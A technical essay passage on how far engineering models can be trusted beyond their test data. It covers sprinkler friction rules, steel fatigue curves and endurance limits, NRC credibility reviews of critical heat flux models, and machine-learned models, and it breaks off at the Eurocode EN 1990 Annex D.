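The limit on fluids matters for fire sprinklers because pipes in unheated buildings may hold antifreeze, which is much thicker than water when cold. If the designer underestimates the friction, too little liquid reaches the sprinklers. NFPA 13, the main American standard for sprinkler systems, prescribes Hazen–Williams for water, with values of *C* that allow for ageing pipe. For antifreeze systems larger than 40 US gallons (about 150 litres), recent editions also require a Darcy–Weisbach calculation, which uses the solution's density and viscosity.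 An inspector can check a system's volume from the drawings, but the physical limit depends on viscosity and speed. A smaller system holding the same cold liquid can therefore have the same error in its friction loss, which the standard allows to keep the rule simple.

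## How far does a fatigue curve hold beyond the tests behind it?

Steel that easily carries a load once can break if the load is repeated often enough, which engineers call fatigue. Cracks start, usually at a weld or a notch, and each cycle lengthens them a little. A busy road bridge might carry a million lorries a year for a century, or a hundred million cycles. A test machine running at ten cycles a second would need almost four months to put one specimen through that many, and a useful curve needs dozens of specimens. Most laboratories stop much earlier, and designers extend the curve to the lives they need. The main obstacle to testing at long lives is time, whereas a large enough apparatus could reach the high Reynolds numbers where pipe formulas were untested.

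### From broken specimens to a design curve

An S–N curve plots the stress range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, against the number of cycles to failure. Stress is force per unit of area, and engineers give it in megapascals (MPa). Over middling lives, test results for steel fall near a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a power law named after Basquin fits them:

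$$N = K\,\Delta\sigma^{-m}$$

Here *N* is the number of cycles to failure, Δσ is the stress range, and *K* and *m* are constants fitted to tests. For most welded joints *m* is about 3, so halving the stress range makes the joint last about eight times as long.

*Models and methods for probabilistic safety assessment of steel structures* (Maljaars, Leander and colleagues, 2025) pools 87 test series on a common joint, a plate with a short piece of steel welded across it. In these tests, 1,477 specimens broke and 249 did not. With *m* fixed at 3, the base-10 logarithm of *K* averaged 12.54, with a standard deviation of 0.30. At a stress range of 100 MPa, that gives a typical life of about 3.5 million cycles, but roughly one specimen in twenty would fail before 1.1 million.

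Half of all joints would fail before the typical life, so code committees set the design curve lower. CEN's *Eurocode 3* (2005), the fatigue part of the European code for steel structures, sets its curves so that 95 percent of specimens should outlast them, at a confidence level of 75 percent. The committee required at least ten test results for each curve. Every type of joint, or "detail", has a class, which is the stress range in MPa that its curve allows for two million cycles. The pooled results above would give the welded attachment a class of about 82, compared with 80 in the code.

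The gap between the two curves allows for scatter, but tests from a single laboratory will understate the scatter. The standard deviation within one test series averaged 0.15, half that of the pool. An engineer with one series would conclude that the one-in-twenty life is 57 percent of the typical life, while the pool gives 32 percent. Maljaars and colleagues also found that scatter grows as the stress range falls. They measured this trend only above 180 MPa so that unbroken specimens would not distort it. If the trend continues below that, the allowance is least adequate at low stress ranges, where most of a bridge's cycles occur.

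A run-out is a specimen that hasn't broken when the experimenter stops the test. It gives only a minimum life, which ordinary least squares can't use. Many analysts leave run-outs out, which discards the longest-lived specimens and makes the fitted life at low stress too short. Treating a run-out as proof that the specimen would have lasted forever overestimates its life. The better method is maximum likelihood, which finds the constants that make all the results most probable, including results such as "at least ten million cycles".

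The *Standard Guide for Statistical Analysis of Linear or Linearized Stress-Life (S-N)* (2023), from the American standards organisation ASTM, advised against extending an S–N curve outside the tested interval, because a straight line approximates the true relationship only within it. It also advised against estimating lives below the 5th percentile, the life that 95 percent of specimens would exceed, because nobody knows the true distribution of lives. The guide's method did not apply to data with run-outs, which are specimens that had not failed when the test stopped. ASTM warned that a straight line may be wrong at long lives, where run-outs are likely, so the guide had no method for the lives that bridge designers most need to estimate.

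ASTM withdrew the guide in January 2024 without a replacement because many of its methods were outdated and there was concern that people were using them where they did not apply. A proposed successor, ASTM's *New Guide for Statistical Analysis of Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength*, would handle run-outs and curved relationships but not loads that vary in size. A 2024 ballot on it drew negative votes that the subcommittee had yet to resolve.

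The straight line also has a limit at short lives. *Analysis of fatigue test data to reassess EN 1993-1-9 detail categories* (Bartsch, Drebenstedt and colleagues, 2020) gives its span in Eurocode 3 as 10⁴ to 5×10⁶ cycles. At 10⁴ cycles a class 90 curve allows a stress range of 526 MPa. That is about 1.5 times the yield strength of a common structural steel, and CEN allows no stress range above 1.5 times yield. At higher stresses permanent deformation becomes important, and a calculation that assumes elastic behaviour no longer describes the joint.

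### Does steel have an endurance limit?

Engineers long drew the S–N curve of steel as a sloping line that turns horizontal between 10⁶ and 10⁷ cycles. The stress range of the flat part is the endurance limit, which codes call the constant amplitude fatigue limit. On this view, a part whose cycles all stay below the limit would never fail. The evidence came largely from run-outs, which are tests stopped before the specimen fails, and these show only that the specimens survived the number of cycles applied.

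Laboratories later built ultrasonic machines that vibrate a small specimen at about 20,000 cycles a second, reaching a billion cycles in 14 hours. In these tests, some high-strength steels broke between 10⁷ and 10⁹ cycles at stresses below their supposed fatigue limit. Their cracks had started inside the metal, often at a tiny impurity, whereas cracks at higher stresses usually start at the surface. This is a change of regime, like the change from laminar to turbulent flow, and tests that ended at 10⁶ cycles could not have revealed it. Maljaars and colleagues describe the same transition but consider it highly uncertain for general use, because it depends so much on the material, the environment and the surface condition.

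The ultrasonic results don't transfer directly to structures. Such fast cycling can heat the specimen and leaves corrosion little time to act, and a small specimen contains fewer impurities than a large part. Welds usually have small surface flaws from the start, so their cracks are less likely to begin inside than cracks in smooth metal.

The International Institute of Welding (IIW), whose recommendations many codes draw on, no longer assumes that welds have a fatigue limit. By convention, its curves used to become flat at 10⁷ cycles. Its recommendations now state that newer tests indicate no such limit, and they continue the curve past 10⁷ cycles with a slope of 22, which lowers the stress range by about 10 percent for every tenfold increase in cycles. They also describe the matter as still under development.

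For a class 90 weld, the IIW curve passes through 52.6 MPa at 10⁷ cycles and about 43 MPa at 10⁹. A constant stress range of 40 MPa would use up the design life after roughly 4 billion cycles. A bridge carrying a million lorries a year would take four thousand years to reach that number, so the older assumption that such a low stress range causes no damage makes no practical difference there. A welded machine part loaded fifty times a second would reach it in under three years.

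Hobbacher and Baumgartner's *Recommendations for Fatigue Design of Welded Joints and Components* (2024) is the third edition of the IIW recommendations. Baumgartner, Hobbacher and Levebvre's *Recent update of the IIW-recommendations for fatigue assessment of welded joints* (2024) describes the new content, which is a method for thin joints and rules for treatments after welding. These treatments change the slope of the fatigue curve as well as its height, so a designer can't allow for one by moving the old curve up.

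### Crack growth and its threshold

Another way to estimate fatigue life is to follow a single crack. The stress intensity range ΔK measures how severely a cycle loads the tip of a crack of depth *a*:

$$\Delta K = Y\,\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$$

*Y* corrects for the shape of the part and the crack. The Paris law, another power law fitted to tests, gives the growth per cycle:

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C\,(\Delta K)^{p} \quad \text{when } \Delta K > \Delta K_{th}$$

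Below the threshold ΔK<sub>th</sub>, the crack does not grow. For steel, *p* is about 3, so adding up the growth from one crack size to another gives a life proportional to Δσ⁻³, the same slope as Basquin's law for welds. This agreement makes sense because crack growth takes up most of the life of a weld that has flaws from the start. It also gives the slope of 3 some physical support.

The threshold is much less certain. BS 7910, a British guide to assessing flaws, uses 2 MPa√m for welds with high built-in stresses. The Probabilistic Model Code, a reference for reliability calculations, gives an average of 4.4 MPa√m. Maljaars and colleagues attribute the difference to test conditions, including the size of the cracks. With *Y* = 1, a stress cycle of 40 MPa would start to extend a crack at a depth of 0.8 mm using the first value and 3.9 mm using the second.

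The law is non-conservative for very short cracks. The average starting flaw in the Probabilistic Model Code is 0.15 mm deep, and a 40 MPa cycle gives it a ΔK of about 0.9 with *Y* = 1. That is below both thresholds, so the calculation predicts no growth. The sharp edge of a weld raises the true ΔK. Experimenters also measure thresholds mostly on long cracks, whose faces press together behind the tip and partly shield it. A crack only a few metal grains deep has little of this shielding, so it can grow below the threshold, and faster than the law predicts.

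Analysts usually get around this by calibrating the starting flaw size so that the calculation reproduces the fatigue lives measured in tests, instead of using measured flaw sizes. This works for joints like the tested ones, but the calibrated size also compensates for errors in the rest of the model, so it can be wrong for a different weld or loading.

### A class 90 weld under mixed traffic

The threshold also explains why small load cycles can matter even when they would do no harm alone. Suppose most cycles on a weld are below the endurance limit, but an occasional heavy lorry exceeds it. The heavy cycles start and lengthen a crack. As the crack deepens, the same stress range produces a larger ΔK, so cycles that were once harmless exceed the threshold.

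To add up cycles of different sizes, engineers use a rule named after Palmgren and Miner:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

*n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of cycles at one stress range, and *N*<sub>i</sub> is the life the curve gives for it. The joint has used up its life when the damage *D* reaches its critical value, usually 1. Small cycles do part of their damage late in the joint's life, so designers typically use a shallower line for them. Haibach proposed a slope of 5 for this line, compared with 3 for the main line.

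A class 90 detail, such as a neat butt weld between two plates, is a good example of how much this choice matters. In the 2005 Eurocode, the sloping line reaches the endurance limit at 5×10⁶ cycles and 66.3 MPa. If every cycle has a stress range of 40 MPa, the designer can count no damage at all. But if some lorries push the stress range above 66.3 MPa, the 40 MPa cycles count as well. With a single slope of 3, the life at 40 MPa would be

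$$N = 2\times10^6 \left(\frac{90}{40}\right)^3 \approx 2.3\times10^7$$

while the Eurocode's change to a slope of 5 gives

$$N = 5\times10^6 \left(\frac{66.3}{40}\right)^5 \approx 6.3\times10^7$$

At a million such cycles a year, and ignoring the damage from the heavy lorries themselves, the weld would last 23 years by the first calculation and 63 by the second.

Other codes extend the curve differently. *Validity of High-cycle Variable Amplitude Lifetime Estimates of Steel Welded Joints* (Deul, Slange and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions of Eurocode 3 with BS 7608, the British fatigue standard, and the American bridge specifications from AASHTO, an association of state highway officials. The last column below shows the result of applying each code's rule to the same class 90 starting line.

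| Code | Where the slope changes from 3 to 5 | Cut-off | Life at 40 MPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurocode 3 (2005) | 5×10⁶ cycles | at 10⁸ cycles | 6.3×10⁷ |
| Eurocode 3, final draft of the new edition | 5×10⁶ or 10⁷ cycles, depending on the detail | at 10⁸ cycles | 6.3×10⁷ |
| BS 7608 (2014) | 5×10⁷ cycles | none | 2.3×10⁷ |
| AASHTO | never | none | 2.3×10⁷ |

The cut-off is a stress range below which a designer may ignore cycles, even when traffic also causes larger ones. For class 90 in the 2005 Eurocode it is 36.4 MPa. A hundred million cycles of 35 MPa would therefore add nothing to the damage sum. If the curve instead continued at a slope of 3, the same cycles would do nearly three times the damage the joint can take.

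The codes agree fairly well on the steep part of the curve because it rests on many constant-amplitude tests. Few tests reach the tail. Maljaars and colleagues call the extended curve largely a matter of convention, though they say it appears to agree reasonably with test data. They add that the second slope depends on the detail, the mix of loads and how many cycles exceed the limit. Deul and colleagues point out that a rule based on the load mix is impractical because designers seldom know the exact mix in advance.

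Deul and colleagues gathered 372 published tests of welded joints under varying loads. A design curve is meant to overpredict the life of about 5 percent of specimens, or 2.5 percent under the British standard. The 2005 Eurocode overpredicted life for 13 percent of specimens, the draft of its successor for 16 percent, and the British and American rules for 9 percent each. The specimens whose lives were overpredicted fell short by 3 to 7 percent on average. These figures exclude the additional safety factors that designers apply. But the factors that CEN recommends for strength range from 1.35 down to 1.00, and a factor of 1.00 adds no margin.

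Most of the overpredictions came from one set of 48 tests by the American engineer John Fisher and colleagues. Without it, the share falls to between 1 and 3 percent for all four codes. But Fisher's tests also had a much larger fraction of cycles below the endurance limit than the others, as many real bridges do. Something peculiar to that programme could explain the result, and a second, similar programme would help to settle whether it does. Until then, dismissing the set as an outlier would be a mistake, because it is the best evidence available for the region in dispute.

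Deul and colleagues conclude that the codes are generally conservative at medium lives but not at long ones. A common remedy, which the British standard and the IIW recommend in some cases, is to set the critical damage below 1, but this shortens every predicted life, including those that are already too short. Deul and colleagues think it more appropriate to adjust the second slope, which affects only the cycles below the limit.

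The British Standards Institution had to publish the new European edition of *Eurocode 3* (2025) as a national standard, although the UK committees had voted against it. They objected partly because the new graphs show the fatigue curve below the endurance limit as a dashed line, to indicate that this part matters only when at least one stress range exceeds the limit. The committees feared that designers would take this as permission to neglect small cycles, and they say that loading with no variation is extremely rare in British civil engineering. The 2005 edition stays in use in the UK until March 2028.

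### Thickness, heat and water

The class of a detail covers a specific shape and quality of weld. Plain rolled steel has class 160, the highest in the 2005 Eurocode, while some joints that carry load through a weld have class 36. At the same stress range on the steep part of the curve, the plain steel lasts about 88 times as long. Some details don't fit the standard slopes, so CEN marks them with an asterisk and puts them one class lower than their strength at two million cycles would justify. This keeps the curve from overestimating their strength at long lives.

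Thick plates have lower fatigue strength than thin ones of the same shape. The extra stress beside a weld reaches further into a thick plate, so a crack of a given depth grows faster. For butt welds in plates thicker than 25 mm, CEN multiplies the strength by (25/*t*)⁰·², where *t* is the thickness in millimetres. A class 90 weld in a 50 mm plate has a strength of about 78 MPa. At a given stress range, its life is 34 percent shorter than in a 25 mm plate on the steep part of the curve and 50 percent shorter on the shallower part. Omitting the correction therefore causes a larger error on the shallower part, which has the fewest tests.

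CEN's fatigue curves assume normal air, protection against corrosion and regular maintenance, and they do not cover seawater corrosion or microstructural damage above 150 °C. In hot or corrosive conditions, damage depends on how long each cycle takes as well as the number of cycles, because slow cycles give corrosion and creep (gradual stretching under load) more time to act. An S–N curve has no axis for time, so moving it up or down can't fully correct for this.

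The fatigue curves that nuclear engineers use come from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code, which includes margins of 2 on stress and 20 on life to account for differences between laboratory specimens and real components. The curves do not explicitly allow for the effect of hot reactor water. *Effect of LWR Water Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials* (NUREG/CR-6909, 2018) updates the results of tests that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored at Argonne National Laboratory. The NRC reports that, under certain conditions, fatigue life in water can be about 12 times shorter than in air for stainless steel, 17 times for carbon and low-alloy steels, and 3 times for nickel alloys.

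A 17-fold reduction would leave a factor of only about 1.2, out of the margin of 20 on life, to cover scatter, surface finish and the size of real parts. NRC therefore uses a separate environmental correction factor:

$$F_{en} = \frac{N_{air}}{N_{water}}$$

Engineers multiply the damage calculated from the air curve by a factor that depends on the temperature, the strain rate, the oxygen in the water and, for some steels, the sulphur content.

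The factor also has limits, because it comes mostly from laboratory tests with simple, regular loading. When researchers strained stainless steel in the pattern produced by an actual sequence of hot and cold shocks, water shortened its life much less than the factor predicted, and they judged the existing code margins sufficient for that loading. Applying the factor to such a component could lead to unnecessary inspections or replacements, but the result covers only one steel and one loading pattern, so it does not justify dropping the factor elsewhere.

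## How does a nuclear regulator decide where a boiling model may be used?

The water in a reactor also has to carry heat away from the fuel, and it does this best while boiling on the surface of the fuel rods. Each bubble that leaves the metal makes room for cooler liquid, so a rod can shed a lot of heat while staying only a little hotter than the water. Above a certain heat flux (heat flow per unit of surface area), called the critical heat flux, vapour keeps the liquid off the metal and cooling suddenly becomes much worse.

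The nuclear reaction inside a fuel rod sets the heat flux, so if cooling worsens, the metal tube around the fuel, called the cladding, heats up until vapour and radiation can carry the same heat away. The cladding may soften or melt before then.

*Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (2019), by NRC reviewers Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, describes two ways that cooling can fail. In pressurized-water reactors, where the coolant is mostly liquid, bubbles probably crowd together until liquid can't reach the metal. In boiling-water reactors, a thin film of liquid climbs each rod in a stream of steam, and cooling fails when the film dries out. The temperature usually rises less after dryout than in the first case, though a rod that stays dry will eventually fail too. The reviewers knew of no complete explanation of either process from first principles.

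Engineers therefore fit models to tests. A typical model has five to ten inputs, such as pressure, mass flux (the flow per unit of cross-section) and quality (roughly, the share of the coolant's mass that is vapour). Although physics often shapes the formula, NRC reviewers treat it as empirical and accept only what the tests confirm, so theory doesn't justify as wide a range for a boiling model as it did for Petukhov's pipe formula.

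### From scatter to a safety limit

To check a pressurized-water reactor, an analyst simulates the fuel during normal operation and during the disturbances that a plant should expect in its lifetime. A computer program divides the coolant between the rods into thousands of small cells and works out the conditions in each. The boiling model then gives a critical heat flux for every cell, and the analyst compares it with the actual heat flux there:

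$$\mathrm{DNBR} = \frac{q''_{\text{critical, predicted}}}{q''_{\text{local}}}$$

DNBR stands for "departure from nucleate boiling ratio". At a ratio of 1, the model predicts that cooling will fail. The NRC wants a higher ratio because the model has errors. Its guidance calls for a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that the hottest rod keeps its cooling.

Analysts get the required ratio from the scatter in the tests. They divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one for each test, so that values below 1 are non-conservative. If these values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

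$$L = \mu - k\sigma, \qquad \text{limit} = \frac{1}{L} + b$$

The factor *k* comes from statistical tables and is larger for small samples because they may understate the scatter. The small addition *b* is often rounding up. With 100 tests, a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.08, *k* is about 1.93, *L* is 0.846 and the limit is 1.18, or 1.19 after rounding up. No cell may then run above about 84 percent of its predicted critical heat flux.

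This calculation assumes the model's errors have the same distribution wherever engineers use it. If the model is less accurate in some region, the margin there is too small, and the formula for the limit does not show this. Much of an NRC review therefore concerns where the test data lie.

### Tests, formula and validation

The NRC has reviewed boiling models since its founding in 1975. When Tony Attard, one of its most experienced reviewers, was about to retire, his colleagues wrote down what he and others had learned to look for. This became the framework by Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (NUREG/KM-0013), issued in March 2019 as a draft for public comment. The NRC's publication page lists only that draft, so the details here come from it. That November, Joshua Kaizer told the agency's independent advisers that he was still working through the comments and that none was major, according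 to the meeting transcript (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2019).

The framework starts from the claim that a model can be trusted and divides it into smaller claims, each necessary and together sufficient, until evidence can settle each one. Kaizer and his colleagues illustrate this with a bridge, which is safe to drive over if it can bear the car and no natural disaster strikes during the crossing. A commuter may accept that somebody has probably checked the bridge, while a haulier with an oversized load needs much better evidence. For a boiling model, the three main claims are that the test data are appropriate, that its developers built it logically, and that they validated it sufficiently.

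To collect test data, experimenters replace the nuclear fuel with electrically heated rods. A full fuel assembly for a pressurized-water reactor may have 17 rows of 17 rods, so they usually test a piece with five or six rows. They hold the flow and pressure steady and raise the power slowly until the temperature reading inside a rod jumps, typically by 11 to 28 °C in under a second. They infer the critical heat flux from the power, its distribution among the rods and a chosen temperature threshold. A slightly different threshold may pick out a different rod.

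The tests are expensive. Five sites have supplied most of the nuclear industry's data, and two of them have closed. Statistical methods also assume that experimenters run the conditions in random order, but a large metal test loop takes a long time to heat and cool, and its seals can leak when conditions change sharply. Operators therefore change conditions gradually, so a slow drift in an instrument could look like an effect of pressure.

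The geometry of the test bundle limits where a model may be used as strictly as the numerical limits do. Metal grids hold the rods apart and stir the flow, so cooling usually fails just below a grid, where the stirring from the previous one has died down. Kaizer and colleagues report that applicants find it very difficult to justify using a model on fuel that differs much from the fuel in the tests. Many approved models apply to only one grid design.

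Reviewers check that a boiling model's formula contains the inputs known to matter and that the model's makers can explain its form. They put little weight on where the constants came from. Kaizer and colleagues argue that even a guessed model could be acceptable, provided that it behaved sensibly and that tests over its whole range of use had established its error. Makers often choose constants that give physically sensible trends over those with the smallest error.

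Validation data are the measurements analysts use to find a model's error, ideally ones nobody used to fit it. Fitting adjusts the model's constants to the training data, so the error on those data is smaller than the error users will see later. The NRC has most often accepted models that used 70 or 80 percent of the tests for fitting and the rest for validation, though the draft elsewhere gives the usual share for fitting as 80 to 100 percent. If every test goes into the fit, the analyst can repeatedly split the data at random, refit the model to one part and check how well it predicts the rest. Kaizer and colleagues estimate that using the same data for fitting and validation can add 2 to 3 percent to the uncertainty, even for a well-made model.

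The error is hard to measure because the experiment gives only one measured critical heat flux, while the program predicts one for every cell. In a bundle with five rows of five rods, the rods divide the coolant into 36 channels, so a program that calculates 48 heights in each channel has 1,728 cells. If the readings of five thermometers on inner rods jump at nearly the same time, there are 20 candidate cells to compare with the measured value, because each rod touches four channels.

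The usual practice is to take the prediction from the cell with the lowest ratio, regardless of where the thermometers jumped. An analyst working on a real reactor has only the predictions and would pick that cell, so the resulting error describes the model as engineers will use it. An approval covers the computer program as well as the formula, because the program supplies the local flow and quality. For pressurized-water reactors, anyone who changes the program or its settings has to repeat the comparison with the test data.

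A boiling model's stated validity range has no interval for how fast conditions change. Experimenters raise the power slowly, while safety analyses follow fast changes such as a sudden loss of flow. Fatigue curves have a similar gap, with no axis for time. Past experience suggests that slow tests give accurate or conservative predictions for fast events, and the NRC has sometimes accepted this for pressurized-water reactors without experiments by the applicant. Boiling-water reactors usually need some experiments with fast changes, partly because these are easier to run on a full-size bundle for that type of reactor.

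### The box and the data inside it

The application domain, where a model is formally allowed, nearly always consists of one interval per input:

$$P_{min} \le P \le P_{max}, \qquad G_{min} \le G \le G_{max}, \qquad \ldots$$

*P* is the pressure and *G* is the mass flux. Two intervals make a rectangle, three make a box, and six make a six-dimensional box. A box is useful because a program can check with a few comparisons whether a point lies inside it.

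The expected domain here means normal operation and foreseeable disturbances. Its shape is irregular because the inputs vary together, and one engineer described it to Kaizer and colleagues as a "hyper-jelly bean". It usually has no written formula.

Separate ranges for pressure and flow can include combinations that nobody has tested, as with thick oils at high Reynolds numbers in pipes. If experimenters have tested low pressure only with low flow, and high pressure only with high flow, the ranges still include low pressure with high flow.

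Corners take up more of the box as the number of inputs grows. A rounded cloud of data that just touches the middle of every face is an ellipsoid, and its share of the box is a matter of geometry:

| Number of inputs | Share of the box inside the ellipsoid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

For six inputs the share is π³/384, or about 8 percent. Real test data don't form an ellipsoid. Experimenters can fill some corners on purpose, and inputs that rise and fall together leave even more of the box empty. But filling a six-dimensional box is impractical. Dividing each input into low, middle and high gives 729 combinations, so 1,000 tests would average fewer than two per combination. Most of those tests will also cluster around normal operating conditions.

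Kaizer and colleagues sort the possible conditions into six kinds of region:

| Region | What data there are | Whether engineers may use the model there |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Data inside and all around | Yes |
| Local hole | Little or none inside, data all around | Generally, if the hole is small |
| Edge | Little or none inside, data on some sides only | Close to the data; further out only with other justification |
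| Justified without data | None nearby, but the model's behaviour is understood | Yes |
| Isolated | None nearby, and the model's behaviour is unknown | No, although it lies inside the box |
| Outside | Beyond the box | No |

The computer's check flags only conditions outside the box. Because the box has corners, it includes isolated regions, and the check treats them the same as well-covered ones.

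Using a model in a region justified without data can be quite safe. For example, many boiling models predict a critical heat flux of zero when the flow is zero. The real value, that of water boiling in a still pool, is much higher, so the prediction is conservative. In an isolated region, a model might happen to give a reasonable value, or it might give a negative heat flux. An analyst would at least notice a negative value, but not a plausible wrong one. Kaizer and colleagues point out that a model's developers tend to know where these regions are, but a new user may not.

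To find empty corners, reviewers usually ask for a plot of every pair of inputs, with the test data and the expected conditions marked on it. Six inputs need 15 plots. This is a real improvement on looking at each input separately, which the NRC used to accept, but pairs can mislead as well. Suppose that tests of three inputs cover these four combinations:

| Pressure | Flow | Quality |
|---|---|---|
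| low | low | low |
| low | high | high |
| high | low | high |
| high | high | low |

Half of the eight corners of the three-dimensional box contain no data, including the one where all three inputs are high, even though every plot of two inputs shows data in all four corners. Plots of three inputs would show these gaps, but they are hard to read on paper, and Kaizer and colleagues knew of no method that considered all the inputs at once.

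There is also no agreed minimum density of data. Reviewers generally judge a region by comparing its data density with that of models the NRC has already approved. This is reasonable if those models have worked well in service, but it would not show whether the accepted density had always been too low. If the fuel may operate in a region where data are sparse, the applicant can show that the model is conservative there or add a penalty to the limit. The NRC prefers to avoid penalties of more than 1 percent because there is seldom a good reason to choose one value over another.

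Kaizer and colleagues suggest limiting a model to a maximum distance from its validation data, but write that no such method existed. That seems too strong as a mathematical claim, because statisticians have long known how to compute the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point. A hull would cut off the empty corners of the box but still include any gaps in the data inside it. Using a distance would require somebody to decide how many bars of pressure count as much as a given change in flow.

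### Four ways to enforce the limits

A range has little effect unless something happens when a calculation leaves it. Kaizer and colleagues rank four arrangements from weakest to strongest:

1. The program does not check. An analyst looks for violations when reading the output.
2. The program prints a warning and carries on.
3. The program reports an error and carries on.
4. The program reports an error and stops.

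The NRC has most often accepted programs that report an error when a simulation leaves the model's range, whether or not the program then stops. Kaizer and colleagues advise against relying on a person to check more than a few simulations, because people miss things. A warning is better, but users may not realise how serious it is, especially if the program prints many others. An error that lets the run continue can be useful when a simulated accident leaves the range briefly, because the analyst can see what happens next, but the analyst must then decide whether any of the results can be used.

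How strict the program has to be depends partly on the organisation using it, because a good quality-assurance procedure can catch what the program lets through. But all four arrangements check only whether each parameter is within its stated range. A simulation can therefore stop because the pressure is slightly above the maximum, where there are data close by, yet run without a warning at a combination of in-range values where there are no data.

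### Where a model is worse than its overall error suggests

Even where there are data, a model can be less accurate in some regions than it is on average. Reviewers used to look for such regions by plotting the error against one input at a time, and if they saw no trend, they concluded that the uncertainty was the same throughout. In 2015, Kaizer deliberately put a non-conservative region in a model, and this kind of check did not reveal it.

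Suppose a model has 1,000 validation tests spread evenly over the ranges of pressure, mass flux and quality. Measured values average 1.00 times the prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.06, except in the corner where all three inputs are in the top quarter of their ranges. There the average is only 0.90. That corner is one sixty-fourth of the tested region and holds about 16 tests.

Those 16 tests share the highest-pressure quarter of a plot of error against pressure with about 234 ordinary tests. They pull the average there down to 0.994, a shift too small to notice against a scatter of 0.06. The plots for flow and quality look the same. The limit calculated from all 1,000 tests is about 1.12, and it is meant to hold a rod's chance of losing its cooling to 5 percent. A rod running exactly at that limit in the bad corner would have a chance of about 45 percent.

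The corner is obvious when all three inputs are viewed together. The sixteen tests there average 0.90, nearly seven standard errors below the rest, which is far more than chance would produce. Kaizer proposed a similar method, in which the analyst picks out a suspicious region by eye, in up to three dimensions, and then uses a statistical test to decide whether the errors there are likely to be random.

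Each test in the search can raise a false alarm. With the usual 5 percent threshold, 14 tests on uniform data have a better than even chance of flagging at least one region. Checking all 64 blocks of the example would almost certainly flag one, so the analyst needs a stricter threshold, which could miss a weak region. The method also takes only three inputs at a time. For pressurized-water reactors, reviewers normally choose pressure, mass flux and local quality, so they might miss a weak region that also depends on grid spacing.

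Kaizer and colleagues report that recent NRC reviews using the method also found several non-conservative subregions that nobody had planted, and these needed more analysis or testing. Most earlier models were approved on the basis of single-input plots alone, and some of them presumably have similar subregions. Whether that matters for a plant depends on how close its fuel comes to the limit in those conditions.

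### How well the framework has worked

Kaizer told the NRC committee that reviewers had used the framework four or five times in two or three years. In one comparison of two reviewers with strong backgrounds in the subject, the one with the document needed less than half as much time as the one without it. This is encouraging, but the two people worked on different reviews, and the comparison measures only speed. A faster review could miss as much as a slow one.

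The committee's members were more concerned about whether the list was complete. Dennis Bley pointed out that a missing item may be noticed only after something has gone wrong, as when a bridge that can bear the weight of every car collapses from vibration. Reed Anzalone, Kaizer's co-author, thought that decades of boiling reviews had made the list about as complete as it could be. Kaizer was sure it was incomplete, and saw publication as a way for other experts to find the gaps. Joy Rempe worried that engineers might work through the list and stop thinking.

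Another weakness Anzalone named is that the framework requires each claim to be true separately, so a reviewer may find it hard to let a large margin in one area make up for a weakness in another. When David Petti questioned them, the presenters said that the evidence needed does depend on the margin, so a model for fuel that operates far from its limit can pass with less evidence.

José March-Leuba asked what would happen if engineers fitted a formula to 188 data points and found twenty years later, with 2,000 points, that it no longer worked. Anzalone replied that the written reasons for the approval would make it possible to see which of those reasons the new data had undermined. This is another argument for recording the data behind a range along with its limits.

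### Models that learn from data

Neural networks and other machine-learning models are also formulas with fitted constants, but with far more of them. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised a benchmark in which teams predict critical heat flux from a shared collection of nearly 25,000 measurements in heated tubes. Kaizer told the committee that his group had borrowed the terms "training data" and "validation data" from machine learning, and that the framework was not specific to boiling. He thought it would suit any model that people believe only because of its data, if the levels of evidence were adjusted.

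On that view, reviewers who could accept a guessed formula could also accept an opaque neural network, provided that the tests were good enough. The tube data would be the first obstacle, however accurate the network was, because a tube lacks the spacer grids, neighbouring rods and unheated guide tubes of a fuel assembly. Engineers use correction factors for these differences when they apply tube data to fuel, and the corrected model needs validation on rod bundles.

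Validation also needs more care with a large collection of data. Experimenters often run long series of tests in which they change one input in small steps. If an analyst sets aside a random 20 percent of the points, nearly all of them will have a close neighbour among the other 80 percent. A low error then shows that the network interpolates well between neighbouring tests, but it is weak evidence that the network predicts well in gaps or at the edges of the data. Withholding a whole laboratory's results, or all the tests above a certain pressure, is more informative.

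Outside the training data, a model's error depends largely on the type of model. For example, the critical heat flux of water boiling in a still pool rises with pressure up to about 70 bar, then falls to zero at the critical pressure of 221 bar. Suppose all the training data are below 70 bar. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, so it can't go beyond the values it was trained on, and its prediction stays roughly level as the pressure increases. A common type of neural network consists of straight-line pieces and continues along the last one, which probably slopes upwards. Both predictions would be badly non-conservative near 221 bar, but neither would look strange on a plot.

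Some researchers train a network to predict only the errors of an older formula, then add its output to the formula as a correction. If the formula includes the fall towards zero, the corrected prediction is more likely to follow it, provided the correction stays small beyond the data. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Another approach is to train several networks from different starting points and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This could flag a combination of conditions that has no data nearby even though each variable is within its range, which checking each variable separately can't do. But networks of similar design may agree on the same wrong answer.

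A subcommittee of ASME is now writing a credibility framework for machine-learning models in general. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, an abstract about that work, lists as the first difficulty keeping one framework broadly applicable when people use such models in so many fields. The boiling framework could be specific because the NRC had reviewed one kind of model for forty years. Its reviewers already knew which inputs mattered, which plots to ask for and how much data earlier models had needed. Engineers in a field without such a history can adopt the same headings, but they must work out for themselves how much evidence is enough.

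## How do design codes limit their own rules, and what may a designer do outside them?

When the NRC approves a boiling model, it can question the people who built it. A building code committee never meets most of the engineers who will use its formulas and never sees their buildings, so it has to write into the code both the limits of the formulas and what designers may do outside them.

### From test results to a design formula

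Annex D of EN 1990, the standard that sets the basis for the other Eurocodes, gives a clear account of how test results become a design formula. The committee starts with a formula for resistance, the load at which a part fails. It works out the prediction *r*<sub>t</sub> for every specimen from the measured dimensions and material strengths, and compares it with the measured resistance *r*<sub>e</sub>. The best straight line through the origin has the slope

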